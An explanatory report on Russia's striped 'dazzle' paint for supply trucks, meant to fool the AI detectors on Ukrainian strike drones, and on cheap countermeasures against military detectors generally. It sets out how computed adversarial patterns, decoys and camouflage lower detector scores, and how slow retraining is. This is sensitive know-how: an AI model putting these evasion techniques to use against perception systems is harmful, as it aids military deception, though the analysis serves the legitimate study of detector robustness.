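# Cheap countermeasures and slow model updates in military AI detectors

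## Striped trucks and the detectors they were painted to fool

A military detector is an AI model that finds or classifies objects in images, sonar, radio signals or other sensor data. Armed forces have long called such software automatic target recognition. Engineers train modern detectors on examples of their targets, so the detectors work reliably only while the targets resemble those examples. An enemy can change that resemblance within days, with paint, old tyres or a decoy. Correcting the model usually takes longer, because people have to collect pictures of the changed target, retrain the model, test it, approve it and load it onto the weapons. The outcome depends on how long each side takes and how much each round costs.

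The war in Ukraine produced a simple case in late May 2026, when Russian supply trucks began to appear in black and white stripes.

### The Hornet and the stripes

That spring Ukraine was hunting Russian supply vehicles far behind the front. Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, interviewed an officer of the First Corps Azov, the National Guard formation that developed the tactic. The officer explained that one person with a backpack may carry supplies near the front, while trucks carry them further back and long haulers with trailers further still, and that the area Russia has to protect grows faster than its means of protecting it. Azov's units therefore modified cheap fixed-wing drones, built for ranges of about 50 kilometres, to reach up to 250. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military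 Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) reports that Oko Gora, a project that counts losses from open sources, found more than 60 trucks burned on two southern highways in three weeks of May.

One of those drones is the Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. It reportedly costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL, while *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) cites a German military analyst's estimate of under €5,000. The drone usually flies along a road at up to 200 metres, with one camera facing forward and one facing down. Its software picks out objects in the video and shows the operator the type of each. The operator chooses one, and the drone steers itself into it from a few hundred metres away. The Azov officer said the drone could do all of this alone, though the unit's policy leaves the decision to strike with the operator.

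The detector has to run on a computer aboard the drone, called an edge device, because jamming can cut the radio link. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives resistance to electronic warfare as a main reason for using AI in these strikes, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Software that flags vehicles also lets one operator oversee several drones at once. If paint keeps the detector from flagging a truck, an operator watching several video feeds may never look at it.

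The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express described a striped KamAZ truck on 30 May, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. By 1 June there were at least two patterns, according to *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), which describes photographs of KamAZ and Ural trucks. One pattern had broad, fairly straight zebra stripes and the other had leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. Russian military bloggers wrote that the paint was meant to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, and one blogger mentioned the Hornet drone specifically. Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when it laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers.

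Reporters called the paint "dazzle camouflage", after the scheme that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Wilkinson's patterns made it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading, whereas the truck paint has to stop a program from classifying the object as a truck. The naval record is therefore poor evidence of whether the truck paint works.

### How a detector is trained, and how it is replaced

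Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at the Military Academy of Belgium, told RFE/RL that engineers train an algorithm on a very large number of labelled images. The algorithm learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label.

In a typical detector the label is a box that someone has drawn around each vehicle, plus a class name such as "truck". The model itself is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each training image it outputs boxes of its own, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far that output lies from the label, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Over many passes it searches for the weights $\theta$ that make this average small:

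$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training images, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's output and $\ell$ the loss. The engineers then freeze the weights and copy them to the weapon.

A detector can improve that average by using any regularity that separates the labelled trucks from their surroundings in those $n$ images, whether or not it relates to what a truck is or does. RFE/RL suggests forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russia puts on its vehicles as obvious visual cues in this war. If most of the training trucks were green, a good part of the score may come from their colour.

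The software reports a detection only when the score passes a threshold, so the paint only has to lower a truck's score enough to miss it. The truck doesn't have to look like a bush or anything else. If a plain truck scores 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5 (invented figures), the paint has to lower the score by a little over 0.3. Lowering the threshold could help the detector, but more things that are not trucks would then pass it. De Cubber makes a related point about training, that a detector that has learned to recognize military buses should not extend the category to school buses. A detector tolerant enough to accept an oddly painted army truck can also accept a civilian vehicle. That is a good reason to keep military detectors narrow, but the narrowness is also part of why paint can defeat them.

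Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". An input is out of distribution when it is unlike anything in the range of appearances covered by the training set. The training then gives no grounds for trusting the detector's output on that input. The detector's score may drop sharply, or it may hold up because the wheels and cab are enough to identify the truck.

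Where the detector's score does drop sharply, flying more missions will not fix it, because a fielded detector's weights normally stay fixed. Someone has to gather and label images of painted trucks. Humphreys estimated that thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles would be needed. Engineers then retrain the model, generally starting from the existing weights and mixing the new images with old ones. They run a regression test to check that the updated model still handles what the previous version handled. After someone with authority approves the result, units load the new weights onto each drone's computer. The update process for the Hornet's model is not public, and Shumlianskyi notes that the manufacturer does not disclose even the drone's general specifications.

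Retraining can also produce false positives. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

Humphreys expected any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life". Once one side retrains its detectors, the other can change the pattern, and the detectors need retraining again. RFE/RL offered the swirling pattern as a sign that this might already be happening, but the dates make that doubtful. Both patterns were in circulation by 1 June, two days after the Defense Express report, which seems too short a time for Ukraine to retrain its detectors, Russia to notice and a second design to reach the road. Different units painting as they pleased would explain the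 pictures just as well. The swirl does show how little it takes to produce a second pattern.

A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too". The spokesperson declined to give specifics, and so did not confirm that the stripes had caused trouble or that anyone had retrained a model because of them.

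### Whether the paint worked

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian regiment of unmanned systems, dismissed the idea on 3 June. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, as quoted in United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He made this prediction within days of the first photographs, had every reason to sound confident, and gave no figures.

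Kolesnyk's claim that Ukrainian crews can burn a striped truck also doesn't settle whether the paint fools a detector, which is what Humphreys was discussing. Humphreys agrees that a human easily sees through the disguise, and Newdick points out that the stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to anyone watching the video. Kolesnyk and Humphreys could both be right, because the paint might lower a detector's scores and still save very few trucks. Newdick supposes that the paint is meant to work while a drone searches on its own, before a person is looking closely. If it fails then, it could be worse than no paint, because engineers could train a detector to look for the stripes, which nothing else on the battlefield has.

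The Azov officer told Altman, in an interview published on 9 June, that no Russian measure had yet protected the supply routes effectively, though one might within a month or so. This is better evidence than Kolesnyk's because the officer was running the strikes and spoke a little later. But the officer was describing everything Russia had tried, including nets and men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads, and did not single out the paint.

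Russian commentators also doubted that the stripes would work. According to Charter 97, the Telegram channel Two Majors said that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had all recognised a striped truck and remarked on its camouflage. This informal test provides little evidence about the Hornet, because the chatbots run on large general models in data centres, while a drone's detector has to fit on a small computer and work on moving video from several hundred metres. The test does suggest that a model with broad enough training can, in principle, recognise a truck despite the stripes.

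Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Unless they have obtained that software since, they have no easy way to test a paint pattern other than by tracking how many trucks they lose.

No public measurement shows how well the paint worked, but a method for measuring it exists. Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) used the classification score of a small off-the-shelf detector, YOLOv4-tiny, to gauge how well camouflage hid people, and compared it with human observers' performance on the same task. An equivalent trial would compare the detector's scores on photographs of one truck, plain and then striped, taken at the same distances and angles and in the same light. A firm answer would require the Hornet's own model, and the side using the detector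 has no reason to publish the result. Combat figures would be even harder to interpret, because operators also find trucks by eye.

There is little later evidence. In July the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a short notice from Humphreys's own group, repeated that striped trucks were unlikely to be in training data but gave no detection or loss rates. Russia's next step is at most weak evidence about whether the stripes worked. In June a group monitoring Crimea reported that Russia was increasingly moving military supplies in civilian-looking vehicles, according to United24 Media's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*. The stripes may have worked less well than hoped, or Russian units may have wanted a disguise that would also fool human operators, which stripes could not do.

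### Two sides and two imbalances

Much of the research on fooling detectors comes from computer security and uses that field's terms, in which the "attacker" is whoever wants the system to fail and the "defender" is whoever runs it. *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems* (Buhrii, 2023), a study of armoured vehicles in satellite images, uses "attacker" for a third party who stands to gain from a wrong prediction. On the road to Crimea, this usage reverses the usual military roles, because the crew sending a Hornet into a fuel truck is the defender and the soldier who painted the truck is the attacker.

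To avoid confusion, this report calls the side that runs and updates the detector the detector side, and the side that changes its equipment or behaviour to defeat it the evading side. A countermeasure is any such change to a target or its surroundings. In the case of the trucks, Ukraine is the detector side and Russia is the evading side. The roles depend on the encounter, so they swap whenever a Russian drone uses its own detector to look for Ukrainian vehicles.

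The two sides need different amounts of time to respond to each other. Update latency, $L$, is the time from a countermeasure's first use to a corrected model running in fielded systems. Until then, the detectors are in a stale period. Reaction time, $R$, is the time the evading side needs to notice that a countermeasure has stopped working and to field another. Painting a truck is quick, but noticing may be slow for an army that has only its own losses to go by. $L$ also includes a wait for training data. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the reporters behind Modern Ghana's article that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough of the painted trucks, which means that the first ones have to get past before there is anything to train on. The Azov officer, speaking about navigation and control links,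 reckoned that "in three months everything can change" in this war. A detector update that took three months could likewise be outdated by the time it was fielded.

It is less obvious which side has to spend more money. Paint is cheaper than engineers' time, and Newdick cites a worry from Schuyler Moore, a former chief technology officer of US Central Command, that programmers could spend inordinate time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. Marijan likewise sees the stripes as a tool of attrition that can waste the other side's resources even if they give the trucks only slight protection. But the evading side pays for every truck it paints, and pays again each time it changes the pattern. The detector side pays once for a corrected model and can then copy it to any number of drones, although each copy still has to be delivered. With enough trucks, repainting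 could in principle cost more than updating the model.

Closing one gap also does not close the other. If the detector side keeps labellers and engineers on call around the clock, it may cut $L$ to days, but the extra spending increases the painters' cost advantage with each new pattern. If it saves up corrections for an occasional large update, it spends less per pattern, but its drones fly for longer with a model that may miss the trucks.

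## Why a small change to a target defeats a trained detector

Nobody outside the war knows whether the striped paint fools the Hornet's detector. But a good deal of evidence about other detectors and disguises suggests that crude changes, such as netting or tyres, fool detectors more reliably than the computed patterns that most research focuses on.

### From pixels to a decision

A colour image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In many detectors, the first layer slides small filters across this grid. Each filter multiplies neighbouring numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. One filter may give a large output wherever dark meets light along a vertical line, and another wherever green meets brown. Later layers combine these outputs to respond to larger things, such as a wheel or a long box. Engineers call the intermediate numbers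 features. Nobody picks these features by hand, and many don't match anything people have a word for.

For each candidate box, the last layer reduces the features to a single score. A common form is

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k h_k, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h_k$ are the features inside the box, $w_k$ their weights, $b$ a constant and $s$ the score that the software compares with its threshold.

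Suppose that a green truck gets 1.2 from its outline, 0.8 from its wheels and 1.4 from its plain green sides, and that $b$ is −2. (These figures are invented, and a real model has thousands of features.) Then $z$ is 1.4 and the score is 0.80. Painting stripes on the truck removes the 1.4 for green sides and takes 0.3 off the outline, because the stripes cut across the edges of the body. Now $z$ is −0.3 and the score is 0.43, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports nothing. A person would still recognize the truck, because the wheels and most of the outline remain visible and people know that trucks are sometimes painted.

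In experiments, too, a detector can miss a vehicle whose score falls only just below the threshold. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put computed roof decals on simulated vehicles seen from the air. In their examples of a detector losing a vehicle, the vehicle's score fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49.

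A target with a high score needs a larger drop before the detector stops reporting it. If the invented truck had started at $z = 3.5$, a score of 0.97, the same stripes would have lowered its score to 0.86 and the detector would still have reported it. Paint should therefore work best on trucks that the detector barely reports already because they are distant, dusty or half hidden by trees.

### Four kinds of change

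Stripes, branches, netting and tyres give a target an unfamiliar look. To use them, the evading side needs to know almost nothing about the detector and only has to guess that its training pictures contained few targets with that look. The natural remedy is to retrain the detector on pictures of these altered targets.

Researchers have put more effort into patterns computed against a particular model, which they call adversarial patches or adversarial camouflage. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its scores. A program that makes an adversarial pattern keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern's colours until the model's score for the target drops. This requires a copy of the model, or a stand-in that behaves enough like it. Retraining can help here too, but an opponent that obtains the new model can run the program again.

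A decoy leads a detector to give a high score to something worthless. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at its Engels-2 air base, next to real ones, and a submarine silhouette with a fake sail at a naval base, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). A detector that reports a painted bomber may be working as trained. To correct it, engineers have to find features that distinguish the aircraft from the painting, such as height or a shadow that moves with the sun. The other side can then build a better decoy.

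The evading side can also remove the signal altogether. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands, so they need no radio link. A detector that recognises drones by their radio transmissions receives nothing from them, and training it on more labelled recordings will not help. The detector side needs another sensor, such as a radar, camera or microphone, and update latency is then the time it takes to buy and install one.

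### Tyres on bombers and a missile seen from above

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 at Engels-2, some 300 miles from Ukraine, with tyres laid over its wings and the top of its fuselage. Pictures of other Russian aircraft under tyres followed. Some observers thought the tyres were padding against drones. The War Zone argued that they were meant to confuse missile seekers that compare an infrared image of the target with a stored library. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which have imaging infrared seekers, and had begun firing a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, which reportedly also has one.

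Schuyler Moore raised her worry about wasted programming time on a panel in Washington in September 2024, when she still worked at US Central Command. As an example, she said that many computer vision models can recognise a plane from above but have difficulty once there are tyres on its wings. If a corrected model took six months, the other side could put something else on the wings the next day.

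Moore's remarks are better evidence about computer vision than about Russian intentions or results, although The War Zone presented them as official confirmation of what the tyres were for. Moore gave no test figures, named no weapon and did not say that the tyres had saved an aircraft. A seeker that matches stored images also does not necessarily contain a trained model of the kind described above, although both depend on the target resembling images supplied beforehand.

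A detector can fail just as badly when nobody is trying to fool it. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25% of the time.

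The 90% in the headline refers to the program's confidence, not its accuracy under good conditions. Simpson said that the program, while it was mostly wrong, "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two conditions, so the test can't show which of them caused the drop in accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data.

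A detector can be highly confident and wrong because training pushes scores towards the correct label on the training images but does nothing in particular to lower them on images unlike those. The score is a weighted sum of features, and an unfamiliar view can still produce large features. The detector's operators therefore can't rely on low scores as a sign that conditions have changed. They also get no warning when a painted truck falls below the threshold, because the software reports nothing.

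### Experiments with camouflaged vehicles

Most experiments on camouflage report average precision, a number from 0 to 100. Researchers rank all of a detector's boxes by score and work down the list. At each step they note the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real vehicles the detector has found (recall). Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision, or mAP, averages again over the types of object. A fall from 90 to 45 is serious, but it does not mean the detector now misses half the vehicles.

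The experiment closest to ordinary military practice used camouflaged vehicles rather than computed patterns. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, took a pretrained detector and trained it further on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all uncamouflaged. They tested it on seven of those types, including tanks, howitzers and a reconnaissance vehicle, using 190 photographs of plain vehicles and 303 of camouflaged ones collected from the web. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 86.6 on the plain vehicles to 56.8 on the camouflaged ones.

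The detector scored 54.1 on vehicles under foliage and 60.4 on those under netting, but 75.4 on those with multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to shape. Branches and nets break up the silhouette and hide the edges, while multi-spectral camouflage changes the surface and leaves the outline largely intact. This is weak evidence against the idea that stripes on a truck would defeat a detector, since they also leave the outline intact. But the multi-spectral result rests on only 69 photographs of four vehicle types, and stripes create strong false edges that a muted covering does not.

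The photographs were also close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles in them generally remained easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling one armoured vehicle from another. A crew that wants to hit any military vehicle at all would care less about that kind of error.

Computed patterns have produced much larger drops, mostly in simulation. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) covered a simulated Audi in a pattern computed against YOLOv3, a widely used older detector. Average precision on the car fell from 90.2 to 2.2. On five other detectors that were not used to design the pattern, plain cars scored between 90 and 98 and patterned cars between 6 and 28. The pattern transferred well, but it was weaker against all five than against YOLOv3. An older pattern from another group, tested in the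 same way, barely affected even YOLOv3.

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) that a pattern computed against one detector often fails against others because it tends to exploit that detector's particular weaknesses. They counted an attack as successful when a detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50%. Their own single-model patterns did poorly against detectors built very differently, but a pattern computed against four dissimilar models at once did better. An enemy that has not captured a weapon's software could therefore compute a pattern against a varied set of public detectors and hope that the weapon's model resembles one of them.

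Neither result provides much evidence about drones detecting trucks from several hundred metres away. Liang and colleagues tested at simulated distances of 5 to 15 metres. Their real-world trial used 1:24 scale toy cars, and the pattern worked less well on them than in simulation.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patterns against a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on overhead views. When they pasted a pattern onto the roofs of cars in existing images, mAP fell from 56.2 to 6.0. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20.0. They then printed computed patterns on paper, laid them on or around three real cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor height of about 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's score for the car fell to between 20% and 75% of its usual level, depending on the car,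 the light and where the paper lay.

Whether that hides a car depends on its original score. A car that normally scores 0.9 would drop to 0.18 at one end of this range and to about 0.67 at the other. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the car in the first case but still detect it in the second. Woo and Lee did not report how often the detector missed the real cars, and they tested the patterns only on the model they had designed them against.

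### Distance, angle and weather

A pattern works only if the camera records it, and distance removes fine detail first. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. If the pattern has 256 dots from side to side, each pixel averages about seven dots across its width, and most of the design is lost. At twice the height, the same decal spans 18 pixels. A painted stripe half a metre wide would span nine pixels at the first height and between four and five at the second. Broad stripes should therefore survive distance better than an intricate computed design.

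In simulation, the decal hid a vehicle from one model in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It worked in 29% of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight overhead, and never beyond 60 degrees. These figures are for a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Against four ordinary detectors, the computed design added at most 2.6 percentage points to the effect of a plain object of the same size.

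Covering the whole vehicle makes a pattern work from more angles, but not all. The pattern that Liang and colleagues designed left the simulated car's tyres bare. The car scored zero from 15 degrees upwards, but still scored 12.5 from ground level, where the tyres are in view. The researchers concluded that tyres are a strong cue for the detector. Russia's painters also covered the wheels and tyres of their trucks, whether or not for this reason.

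Laboratory results also look stronger when each pattern only has to work on one image. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, and every one succeeded. A single decal designed to work across all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded on 10 of the 24. An army painting trucks needs the second kind, because it can't control which frame the drone will record. When the researchers printed their decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, it failed in all 21 photographs taken within the simulated range of heights, though that sample is too small to rule out the 12% success rate predicted by the simulation.

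Bad weather weakens the roof pattern's effect, but it also makes vehicles harder to detect. When Woo and Lee added artificial rain, fog, snow and brightness changes to their images, the average drop in score caused by the pattern shrank from 73% to 64%. The same effects cut the detector's mAP on cars with no pattern from 56.2 to 34.2, so fog may protect a convoy more than the pattern does.

### RAND's doubts about computed patterns

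Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) judged that computed patterns for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. Their study for the American research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, predates most of these experiments.

For their main trial, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They gave the evading side every advantage, including full knowledge of the three models it had to fool. Digital versions of the patterns cut detection almost to zero. Printed versions interfered with the models only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), a height at which a model might detect the Jeep as two separate objects. For surveillance aircraft that watch from much further away, the researchers estimated that a pattern might have to be the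 size of a football field, which is too big for a moving target.

They also argued that a pattern would have to work almost all the time. Even if it succeeded in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still yield a correct detection every 3.3 seconds on average. That calculation assumes errors in successive frames are independent, which favours the detector. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a truck in one will probably miss it in the next.

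The height limit depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, so a longer lens or sharper camera would raise it. Woo and Lee recorded large drops in the detector's score at 40 and 60 metres with a sheet of paper that fits on a car roof. This weakens the claim that moving vehicles cannot use such patterns, but it is far from showing that a truck could hide from a drone a few hundred metres away.

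Zhang and colleagues also base their conclusion on the attacker's need for inside knowledge, but their own data support this reason less well. In a side experiment on tiny photographs of everyday objects, an attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Both could alter every pixel digitally, which someone painting a real target cannot do. Even so, the experiment suggests that distance protects a detector better than secrecy does. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still cited the RAND study for the view that academic attacks may fail in real situations.

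Detectors are still vulnerable to cheap disguises. The researchers doubted computed patterns partly because ordinary methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. In their test of software that identifies speakers from voice recordings, the software was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% after they added noise computed to mislead a speech model. Adding plain static reduced its accuracy to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed noise, which the researchers had designed against transcription software, but the more effective methods were still remarkably simple.

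The same study tested retraining under easy conditions. Corner reflectors are cheap metal shapes that show up brightly on radar. When Zhang and colleagues added simulated ones to vehicles in radar images, a detector's mAP fell from 57 to 32. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, its mAP recovered to 56. They already knew what the reflectors looked like and could generate as many examples as they wanted, advantages that the side using a detector in a war usually lacks.

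### Why not train a broader detector?

Training the detector on trucks in every colour and pattern could stop paint from mattering, but it risks false alarms, as with De Cubber's military and school buses. RFE/RL notes that the roads where Ukraine hunts supply trucks also carry civilian traffic. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use such a road in a day and 20 of them are military (all figures are invented). A narrowly trained detector finds 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the civilian vehicles, about 5. A broadly trained one finds 18 but wrongly flags 5%, or 49. It catches half as many military trucks again, but nearly three-quarters of its alerts are false. An operator has to reject each false alert, and a drone attacking without an operator might hit the civilian vehicles.

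Training a detector to recognise a truck in any paint can make it worse at telling military trucks from civilian ones. The detector has to ignore paint and rely on the cab, the wheels and the shape of the body. These features are hard to change, but supply trucks largely share them with civilian traffic, since civilian hauliers also drive KamAZ trucks. The features that are cheap to change, such as paint, are largely the ones that mark a supply truck as military.

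Tanks and howitzers have no close civilian equivalent, so a broad detector should raise fewer false alarms for them than for targets that resemble civilian objects. Stein and colleagues offer some support for this. They used image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to training photographs, then retrained the detector on a mixture of edited and original pictures. The best mixture raised mAP on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without reducing performance on plain vehicles. However, the version that did best on multi-spectral camouflage reached only 64.9 on camouflaged vehicles overall. The researchers did not report how often any version flagged a civilian lorry.

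## What a countermeasure costs and how quickly it spreads

A Russian supply officer can't show the detector a patterned vehicle and read off the score, as the researchers in those experiments could. The officer first has to suspect that a detector is helping to find the trucks, then guess what it relies on, try a change on a few vehicles, judge whether it helped, and get other units to copy it. Getting the materials is usually a small part of the total effort. Judging whether the change helped is the hardest step and may well be the slowest.

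### Suspecting a detector

An army can't tell from its losses alone that it is facing a detector, because a burned truck looks the same whether a person or a program spotted it. It can learn more from captured drones. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russian technical intelligence has examined Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, which use AI to steer themselves through the final attack. With a working detector from such a drone, engineers could drive painted trucks past the camera and compare the scores without risking a crew. But they need software they can run, and the Hornet that Russia dismantled reportedly came without it.

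Ukraine had been using the Hornet drone since the spring of 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, and the first reports of striped trucks date from the end of May. Even if "spring" means 1 March, Russia began painting trucks within about three months of first facing the drone. This is the closest public figure for how long a camouflage response to an AI detector takes. The estimate assumes that the stripes were a response to the Hornet, and it excludes the time Russia needed to judge whether the paint worked and adopt it more widely.

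Guessing what the detector relies on can cost almost nothing, and trying out paint costs little more. In Modern Ghana's article, Marijan called the stripes "a relatively quick and low-cost tool". Some photographs suggest that the painters only put white over the truck's dark green, although Newdick could not rule out that they had also added black. Nobody has published a price, but a few tins of paint and an afternoon's work per truck seems a fair guess.

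### Decoys and the weapons they absorb

Decoys have better-documented prices. In 2023, a copy of the American M777 howitzer made from old sewer pipes cost under $1,000, according to a CNN report republished by Metinvest (2023), the Ukrainian steel company that built it. The real gun costs several million dollars. Russia often attacks artillery with Lancet drones, which cost $30,000 to $35,000 each by Ruzic's figures, so a Lancet used on the copy costs at least 30 times as much as its target.

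The gap is wider for missiles. Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M* compares a decoy worth up to $25,000 with a ballistic missile worth up to 160 times as much. In 2022 Russia fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, at $6.5 million each, at wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher, according to a Washington Post report cited in Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024). Another Russian drone crew called in an Iskander on what it thought was an M270 rocket launcher among trees. A Czech blogger cited by Kyiv Post identified the target as an inflatable. The Kyiv Post article gives the Iskander's price as $3 million, so the ratios are approximate.

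People appear to have chosen the target in the M270 case, and the other reports don't mention a detector. These cases therefore show which attacks a decoy can draw, but not how easily it fools an AI model.

Decoys also compare much less favorably with cheap weapons. A $25,000 decoy that absorbs one $6,000 drone, priced like the Hornet, loses money unless it also saves something valuable. Fake howitzers at $1,000 each still cost less than the drones they absorb, but only if the enemy attacks enough of them. If one in five draws an attack (an invented share), the army has to field $5,000 worth of fake howitzers for each $6,000 drone absorbed, though it can keep using the other four.

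The real share of decoys destroyed is unknown. Metinvest's spokesman told CNN that the company counts the decoys destroyed, not those produced, and that "many hundreds" had been destroyed. Less than three weeks earlier, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine starts utilizing iron decoy equipment to deceive Russian strike drones* (2023) had reported that the company had supplied just over 250. Either the company had supplied far more by then or the spokesman overstated the losses.

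Decoys also tend to get more expensive as the enemy learns to spot them. Metinvest's first models were crude. Later ones combined plywood with enough metal to give off a convincing heat signature, which plywood alone does not. According to a 2025 Euromaidan Press summary of a report in *The Times*, Russian drones and satellites could tell traditional inflatables from real equipment by May 2025, and Britain was sending lifelike flat-packed copies instead. In September 2025 the Snake Island Institute described drone crews checking suspected decoys with several sensors and against databases, and judged that fully automating these checks remained out of reach.

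But a decoy doesn't have to be perfect. In the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, two US Army officers explain that jamming and air defences push both sides towards cheap drones with low-resolution video. In such video, painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment can pass for a Patriot air defence battery. Even a decoy that analysts recognise a day later has given the real battery time to move or fire.

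### What a surviving truck proves

An army can tell fairly easily whether a decoy works by whether the enemy attacks it. Metinvest's designers looked at how long each decoy design lasted in the field and redesigned any that survived too long. Some decoys transmit the result themselves, such as the Russian decoy drones whose live cameras reveal where Ukraine's air defences are, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*. But an attack on a decoy doesn't show whether a person or a detector mistook it for a real target.

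The enemy's claims are less reliable evidence. Russian officials said in May 2025 that they had destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year claimed as many as five more, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. The two officers at the Modern War Institute take this as evidence that the decoys work. They may be right, but the Russian officials could also have exaggerated, or counted a single launcher or radar as a system.

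When camouflage works, a drone flies past without reporting the truck, and the driver may never know the drone was there. A truck may also survive because no drone came, the operator chose another vehicle, or the weapon malfunctioned. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If that vehicle had been painted with stripes, its crew would have had good reason to credit the paint. Losing a truck is also weak evidence that the camouflage failed to fool the detector, since the operator may have spotted the truck by eye.

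Small trials are misleading. Suppose that each truck on a supply run has a 10% chance of being destroyed by drones, and that painting stripes on it makes no difference (both assumptions are invented). If 20 striped trucks set out, the chance that all of them arrive is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. About one in eight units that ran this trial would lose no trucks, and might well recommend the stripes to others.

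A fair comparison needs many more trucks, unless the paint works extremely well. The table below gives the number of trucks an army would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, if plain trucks still suffer 10% losses. The last column is based on the open-source count of more than 60 burned trucks in three weeks of May, or about 20 a week, and on the assumption that half the traffic is striped.

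| Losses among striped trucks | Trucks needed, plain and striped | Trucks lost during the trial | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 of each | 11 | 1 week |
| 5% | 435 of each | 65 | 4 weeks |
| 7% | 1,350 of each | 230 | 3 months |

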